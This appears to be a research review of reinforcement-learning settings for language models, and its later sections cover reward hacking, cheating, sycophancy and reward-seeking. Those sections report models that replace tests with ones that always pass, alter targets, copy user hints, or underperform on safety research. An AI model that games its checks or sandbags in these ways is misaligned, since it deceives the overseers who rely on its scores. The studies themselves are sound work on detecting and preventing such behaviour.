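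A learning rate that is too high fails differently from one that is too low. The billion-parameter model in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reached 52.6% accuracy after 80 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001. At three times that rate, accuracy rose to 47.8% and then fell to 37.2%. At about a third of it, accuracy was 45.4% and still rising, so longer training might have closed the gap. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), a rate four times the best one reduced the reward to almost zero. The model kept writing answers of the maximum length, which also slowed each update.

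Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much developers can gain from tuning. They searched six settings, including the learning rate, clip range, KL coefficient and group size, using a smaller model from the same family for the trials. These are the average accuracies on four tests:

| Model | Recommended settings | Tuned settings |
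|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 81.2% | 82.9% |

The recommended settings came from a popular software library and worked much better for the Qwen models than for Llama, so a default that suits one model family can be a poor choice for another.

The learning rate also has to change with the batch size. Cheng and colleagues started with a rate of one millionth for batches of 1,024 answers, then compared three ways of setting it for batches of 8,192. Keeping the same rate made learning slow, and multiplying it by eight made training unstable. Multiplying it by the square root of eight, to get 2.8 millionths, worked best. With this square-root rule, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* found nearly identical learning curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts. Without it,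 a larger batch did worse, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence against large batches.

### Adapter rank

To save memory, developers often freeze the original model and train only a small addition, called an adapter. The usual method, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000 and a rank-1 adapter has about 8,200.

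In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems using adapters of different ranks. The model averaged 40.5% at rank 1, 42.3% at rank 8, 43.9% at rank 16 and 42.5% at rank 32, compared with 44.9% when all the weights were trained. The researchers therefore advise against very low ranks.

The evidence for this is weak. *What Broke & Why* suggests that detecting most of these differences would take dozens of seeds per configuration. The reported averages are also higher than the plain averages of the six benchmark scores. By the plain average, rank 32 scored 36.6%, the same as the model before training. The paper calls the learning rate decisive, but the two rates in its results table, one twice the other, both scored 42.3%.

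The adapter's starting values had a much clearer effect. With PiSSA, which sets them from the strongest directions in the original weights, accuracy collapsed to 0.2%, too large a drop to be chance. DoRA, the best adapter design, beat standard LoRA by 4.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 0.2 at 7 billion.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of several models, then kept only the strongest single direction of the change in each weight matrix. After rescaling, these rank-1 changes recovered about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. This seems to contradict the advice against rank 1, but these changes were extracted after full training, while a rank-1 adapter is restricted from the start. The model may need more freedom during training, even if the final change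 is simple.

### What raises the ceiling and what changes the speed

A setting can make training faster without improving the result that the model would eventually reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to separate these effects in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They fitted this curve to the share of new maths problems that a model solved:

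R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

C is the amount of compute, R₀ is the starting score and R_max is the ceiling. Half of the total gain has occurred when C reaches C_mid, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

| Change | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Batch size of 512, 768 or 2,048 | 0.605, 0.610, 0.645 |
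| Longest answer raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | from 0.610 to 0.645 |
| Much larger model | from 0.610 to 0.710 |
| Groups of 8, 16, 24 or 32, with the same total batch | 0.585, 0.610, 0.590, 0.595 |

A larger batch raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, a run with a batch size of 768 has made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 hours of processor time, while a run with a batch size of 2,048 has made 21%. A developer who compared them at that point would probably choose the smaller batch and end up with the lower ceiling.

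Loss averaging, advantage scaling and the choice of training questions mostly affected how fast models learned. Khatri and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether their method for training on slightly outdated answers also raises the best performance a model can reach.

Whether a setting changes the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe, but removing it from the final recipe made little difference for the same model. The upper clip limit strongly affected the ceiling with DAPO's loss but hardly mattered with CISPO, a loss that caps each token's weight in the update without dropping any tokens. Developers can therefore sometimes avoid tuning a sensitive setting by choosing a different loss.

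Later work is more cautious about estimating ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve levels off only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of computing fits about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of computing. This line has no ceiling, so fitting it to a short run cannot show which of two settings has the higher ceiling. Both formulas predicted maths scores reliably up to about twice the computing used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. The main predictions by Khatri and colleagues also covered only a doubling, from 50,000 to 100,000 hours in their longest run.

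The starting model can limit the result more than any of these settings. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways. The better direction depends on the puzzle. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, models taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while those taught both reached at least 95%. Reinforcement learning taught them which method to use for each puzzle, but no new method appeared. The researchers report that the results held under various hyperparameter changes.

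### Comparison with game and robot agents

A badly chosen learning rate can ruin training in all three fields. The discount factor is very important for simulated robots but usually plays no part in language-model training. The maximum answer length may have a partly similar role for language models, because it limits how long a chain of reasoning can be and still earn a reward.

For robots, normalising advantages raised PPO's score but also made it more sensitive to its settings. The effect of normalisation on language models depends on how difficult the problems are and whether there is a KL penalty.

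The starting policy matters in both robotics and language model training. Robots learn faster if their first actions are small. A language model's earlier training determines how often it succeeds by chance, and therefore what GRPO can reinforce.

No language-model study has nearly as many runs as the largest robot sweeps. Experiments with large models mostly change one setting at a time and use few seeds, so they can miss the effects of combining settings, such as the KL penalty and divided advantages. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could do 910 runs to compare recipes only because their models were tiny.

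For both Atari agents and language models, the best batch size in short trials can be a poor choice for long training. Longer runs shifted the best choice towards very small batches in several Atari games, but have so far shifted it towards large batches for language models.

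## Training settings and unwanted behaviour

When a model exploits a loophole in its reward, its score keeps rising, so developers cannot detect the problem from the score. Training can also make habits more common that the reward does not target, such as agreeing with the user. The settings, the starting model and the length of training influence which habits a model ends up with.

### When reward hacking takes over

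*SimHack* used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. It covered 325 runs with 33 recipes and labelled each of more than 19 million rollouts as correct, hacking or other.

The tasks in each run had one of two deliberate loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a test function but did not show it, so the model could write its own test and earn full reward by passing it. In the other 20 runs, the checker also accepted code that passed only the examples in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers.

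The onset of reward hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks:

t₅₀ = min { t : Hₜ ≥ 0.5 }

Here Hₜ is the share of hacks at step t. If Hₜ never reaches one half during a run, the onset is set to the last step. With the first loophole, even a correct program counts as a hack if it comes with a harmful test, such as one that accepts a placeholder answer. The onset therefore shows when hacking becomes common, which may differ from when the model stops solving problems.

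Some models that hacked more before training took much longer to reach the onset than models that hacked less. The same starting model also reached the onset at very different times under different recipes, and the timing differed between runs of a single recipe.

With more rollouts per problem, hacking began earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack that training can reinforce. But each step normally used 16 problems, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem also raised the number of answers per step from 256 to 1,024. Since the start of hacking is measured in steps, some of the effect may come from the extra data.

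Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common practice, than it did with many other problem orders. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with the hacks.

### Predicting the onset

The researchers also built a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model in question. It ignores the network's weights and tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result on each problem:

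1. The starting model answers each problem many times, which gives the initial probabilities.
2. At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that the recipe would use and draws results at random from these probabilities.
3. It compares each result's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, because learning to hack one can encourage hacking on others.

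Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is:

Δ_new = Δ + η·(A·Δ + b)

Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack, each relative to "other". η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens existing changes, and b adds new ones. A and b both depend on the results just drawn, and the simulator learns how from real runs.

In the main test, the simulator learned from ten runs of the smaller model with one recipe, then predicted the median onset of the larger model under eight recipes. For comparison, the researchers also estimated each median from five real runs of the larger model and checked both predictions against five other runs:

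| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator's error | Error from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
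| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The errors of exactly zero suggest that no run with the lower learning rate reached the onset of hacking, so all of them were assigned the last step. If so, lowering the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 delayed hacking, though it may also have slowed learning of the task. Without this easy case, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still about half the 26.9% for five real runs.

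The researchers then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before hacking began was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison favours the new orders, because one of the ordinary orders put the problems most prone to hacking first. The new orders delayed hacking but did not remove the loophole.

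The simulator needs little compute once it has learned. Its ten reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. However, the simulator works only for problems from the same pool, and someone must already know how to detect the hacks. The 11.3% figure comes from one loophole and models with at most 4 billion parameters. The second loophole was tested with only one recipe per model size, so those tests provide little evidence about the effects of settings.

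### Habits that spread with the reward

A behaviour can become more common during training even if the reward doesn't score it directly, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average value changes between generations.

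Let s measure a trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer follows a hint from the user and 0 otherwise. If Pₜ is the probability of each combination of prompt and answer at step t, the trait's average level is:

Tₜ = Σ Pₜ·s

An update multiplies each probability by some factor ω = Pₜ₊₁ / Pₜ, so the new level is:

Tₜ₊₁ = Σ Pₜ₊₁·s = Σ Pₜ·ω·s = average(ω·s)

The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω under the old ones is 1. Subtracting the old level therefore gives a covariance:

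Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = average(ω·s) − average(ω)·average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common if training raises the probability of answers that have it by more than average. If the same answer can get a different trait score after the update, the equation needs a second term, average(ω·Δs). The score can change when researchers measure the trait inside the network, but not when they judge it from the text alone.

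Suppose a model guesses evenly among four options, one of which the user suggests. An update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.3 and each wrong answer by 0.9. The share of answers that follow the hint then depends on how often hints are right:

| Hints that are right | Average ω for answers that follow the hint | Share that follow it, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 25% → 23.5% |
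| 25% | 1.00 | 25% → 25% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 25% → 27.5% |
| 90% | 1.26 | 25% → 31.5% |

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Except in a control group, each question came with a user's suggestion, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They ran each condition with three seeds.

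To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 questions, once with each of two different wrong hints. They took how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that same option when the hint suggested the other one. The difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The reward rule was the same throughout, so whether the habit appeared depended on the training data.

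The change calculated from the equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition. This shows that sampling can estimate the covariance well, but it doesn't test a theory of learning, because the equation is true by definition. The equation also requires the probabilities after the update, so it can explain a change but not predict one.

Copying the hint was probably also useful during training. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room to work out the answer, and copying a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing among four options. A model that could do the arithmetic reliably would gain nothing from copying, so the 50% result may not carry over to stronger models.

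### How the starting model matters

If two habits earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start has an advantage. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which the policy chooses among a few actions. Each action has a number θ, and a higher θ makes the action more likely. Training changes θ in proportion to:

πᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄)

Each action's parameter θᵢ changes in proportion to πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where πᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Suppose actions A and B both earn 1 and all others earn 0. If A starts at 30% and B at 10%, the average reward is 0.4. A's θ then grows in proportion to 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 and B's to 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though both earn the same reward.

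Even if A and B start equal, chance can give one an early lead, which then tends to grow. In Geodesic's simulations, the final mixture varied more between runs with a small batch and a high learning rate than with a large batch and a low learning rate. These settings may therefore affect how much a model's behaviour depends on the random seed. The toy model has only three actions and one task, so it does not show how strong the effect is in language models.

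*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each model returned two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and earned a reward if the test passed. It could cheat by editing the test or by changing the numbers or the target, but the researchers could still check the arithmetic exactly.

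When trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two of eight publicly available models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models almost never cheated. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers when it always picked the most likely token, and in 85% with ordinary random sampling.

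Removing the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, so a small fault in earlier training was enough to change the outcome for this model. Other models reacted differently. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, so a recipe that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

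The starting point also affected how models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen model replaced the test with one that always passes. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach.

The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, another language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Agreement between the judge and human annotators was moderate to substantial, so these rates are less certain than those in the original task.

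### Penalties for cheating

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to suppress cheating by reducing its reward. A genuine solution earned 1, a solution obtained by cheating earned 1 − p, and a failure earned 0. They tested p values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

These penalties still make cheating better than failing. With GRPO, whether an update encourages cheating depends on the rest of the group. In an invented group of eight with three genuine solutions, three cheats and two failures, the result would be:

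| Penalty p | Reward for cheating | Group average | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | encouraged |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 | encouraged |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | discouraged |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | discouraged |

If a group contains no genuine solution, cheating answers still score above the group's average under all of these penalties. Even a small penalty puts them below the average if every answer either solves the problem or cheats. Penalties therefore work best on problems that the model can already solve, and a larger penalty discourages cheating in more groups.

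In the experiments, every penalty brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it further. True performance recovered and kept improving. Penalties also cut the cheating rate on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

Telling the model not to cheat worked faster but damaged its performance. The share of problems it solved fell to zero with the stricter of two warnings and settled near 40% with the milder one. Cleaning the fine-tuning data gave the best result, and the model solved about 78% of problems. The penalty experiments covered one model and a form of cheating that a program can detect by comparing files. A penalty based on a less reliable detector could teach a model to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating.

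### Varied training and reward-seeking

A model can learn a particular trick for earning reward, or it can learn reward-seeking, which means working out what its grader will reward and doing that. A reward-seeker may behave well throughout training because the grader rewards good behaviour, but it may behave differently when it predicts that the grader will reward something else or that its behaviour won't be graded.

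One hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores it with a toy model in which the expected reward in an environment is:

R = p·S + (1 − p)·L

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, S is its expected reward when it does, and L is its expected reward when it relies on skills learned for that environment. Reward-seeking starts out rare but more effective, so p is tiny and S is greater than L. Training raises the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to:

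p·(1 − p)·(S − L)

A rare habit grows slowly at first, so L may catch up with S before reward-seeking becomes common. But suppose reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to all the others, while the local skills do not carry over at all. With N environments, reward-seeking grows N times as fast, while each local skill improves at its usual rate. The number of environments needed for reward-seeking to become common before L catches up with S is then roughly proportional to 1/p, so a habit that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

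The result depends on these assumptions. If local skills carried over as well as reward-seeking, adding environments would speed up both and give reward-seeking no special advantage. In this toy model, adding environments also increases the total amount of training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework published by van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, makes a similar prediction for a fixed amount of computing.

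Measuring reward-seeking is difficult because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to help may give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders prefer one coding style and the user or developer prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is:

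grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

If the first copy uses style A 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that sides with the user or developer has a negative gap.

The method gave sensible results on models with known habits. The average gap on one coding style was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Three models were each trained to please a different party (the user, the grader or the developer), and each sided most with that party on short Python tasks.

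The researchers then tested several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities stayed fairly flat and near zero. In two honesty tests, behaviour depended much more on what the model believed the grader rewarded at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

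This is evidence that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but it does not show that task variety caused the increase. The checkpoints differed in how long they had trained, and the experiment did not compare more and less varied sets of tasks. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on equal numbers of rollouts from, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments and compare their grader gaps.

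### Length of training

Longer training can replace one habit with another instead of just refining it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse typically went through three stages:

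1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Each stage could last a long time and end suddenly. In the example run, the mouse learned to seek cheese only after more than 2,000 updates, so a developer who stopped at 2,000 would have had a mouse that seeks the corner. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse achieved a perfect training score but never learned to seek cheese elsewhere.

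At higher discount factors, the mouse took longer to reach the second stage. When the cheese was in a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes, a discount factor of 0.99 made the mouse skip that stage entirely. This is probably because wandering reduces the reward less at a higher discount factor. Taking 20 extra steps reduces it by 46% at 0.97 but only 18% at 0.99.

The researchers explain the stages as a trade-off between simplicity and regret, which is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return. Their measure of complexity reflects how precisely the network's weights must be set. In an idealised form of learning, the simpler policy wins until the number of episodes, n, satisfies:

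n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

If the better policy is 100 units more complex and reduces regret by 0.1, the switch to it comes after about 9,100 episodes. If the reduction is only 0.01, the switch comes after about 117,000. Unwanted behaviour that barely lowers the score could therefore last a long time. In the experiments, complexity rose sharply as regret fell, as the theory predicts, but the researchers have not proved that ordinary training follows the same rule.

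The network can also keep changing after its behaviour has settled. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that several measures of internal complexity kept falling in the third stage, although the mouse's policy was almost fixed.

More training can also make unwanted behaviour worse. In one of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeded 80% of the time and hacking always succeeded. If hacking started out rare, the policy first learned to work honestly but switched to hacking after enough training. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research than on matched capabilities research, and that this gap grew during reinforcement learning.

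### What a sweep would have to record

A sweep of training settings would rank a successful cheat as highly as a genuine solution if it recorded only the final reward. To tell them apart, researchers need a separate measure of true performance and a label for how each sampled answer earned its reward. They need both at several points in training, because a configuration that looks safe may not have trained long enough for cheating to start.

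Some unwanted behaviours appear only when researchers change the task. They can give the model wrong hints, move the cheese in a maze away from the corner where it was during training, or create a conflict between what the grader supposedly favours and what the user wants. Researchers should also run these tests on the starting model, with enough samples to find rare behaviours. If a model hacks once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 256 answers has a 23% chance of including at least one hack, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

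An average over seeds can hide the runs in which a habit takes over early, so *SimHack* also predicted the step by which 20% of runs would have reached the onset.

Labelling every answer is practical if a program can recognise the habit. If people have to judge it, they can label a random sample at each checkpoint. With 400 answers, the standard error for a habit that occurs in 10% of answers is 1.5 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to notice a rise to 20%, but detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take tens of thousands of answers.
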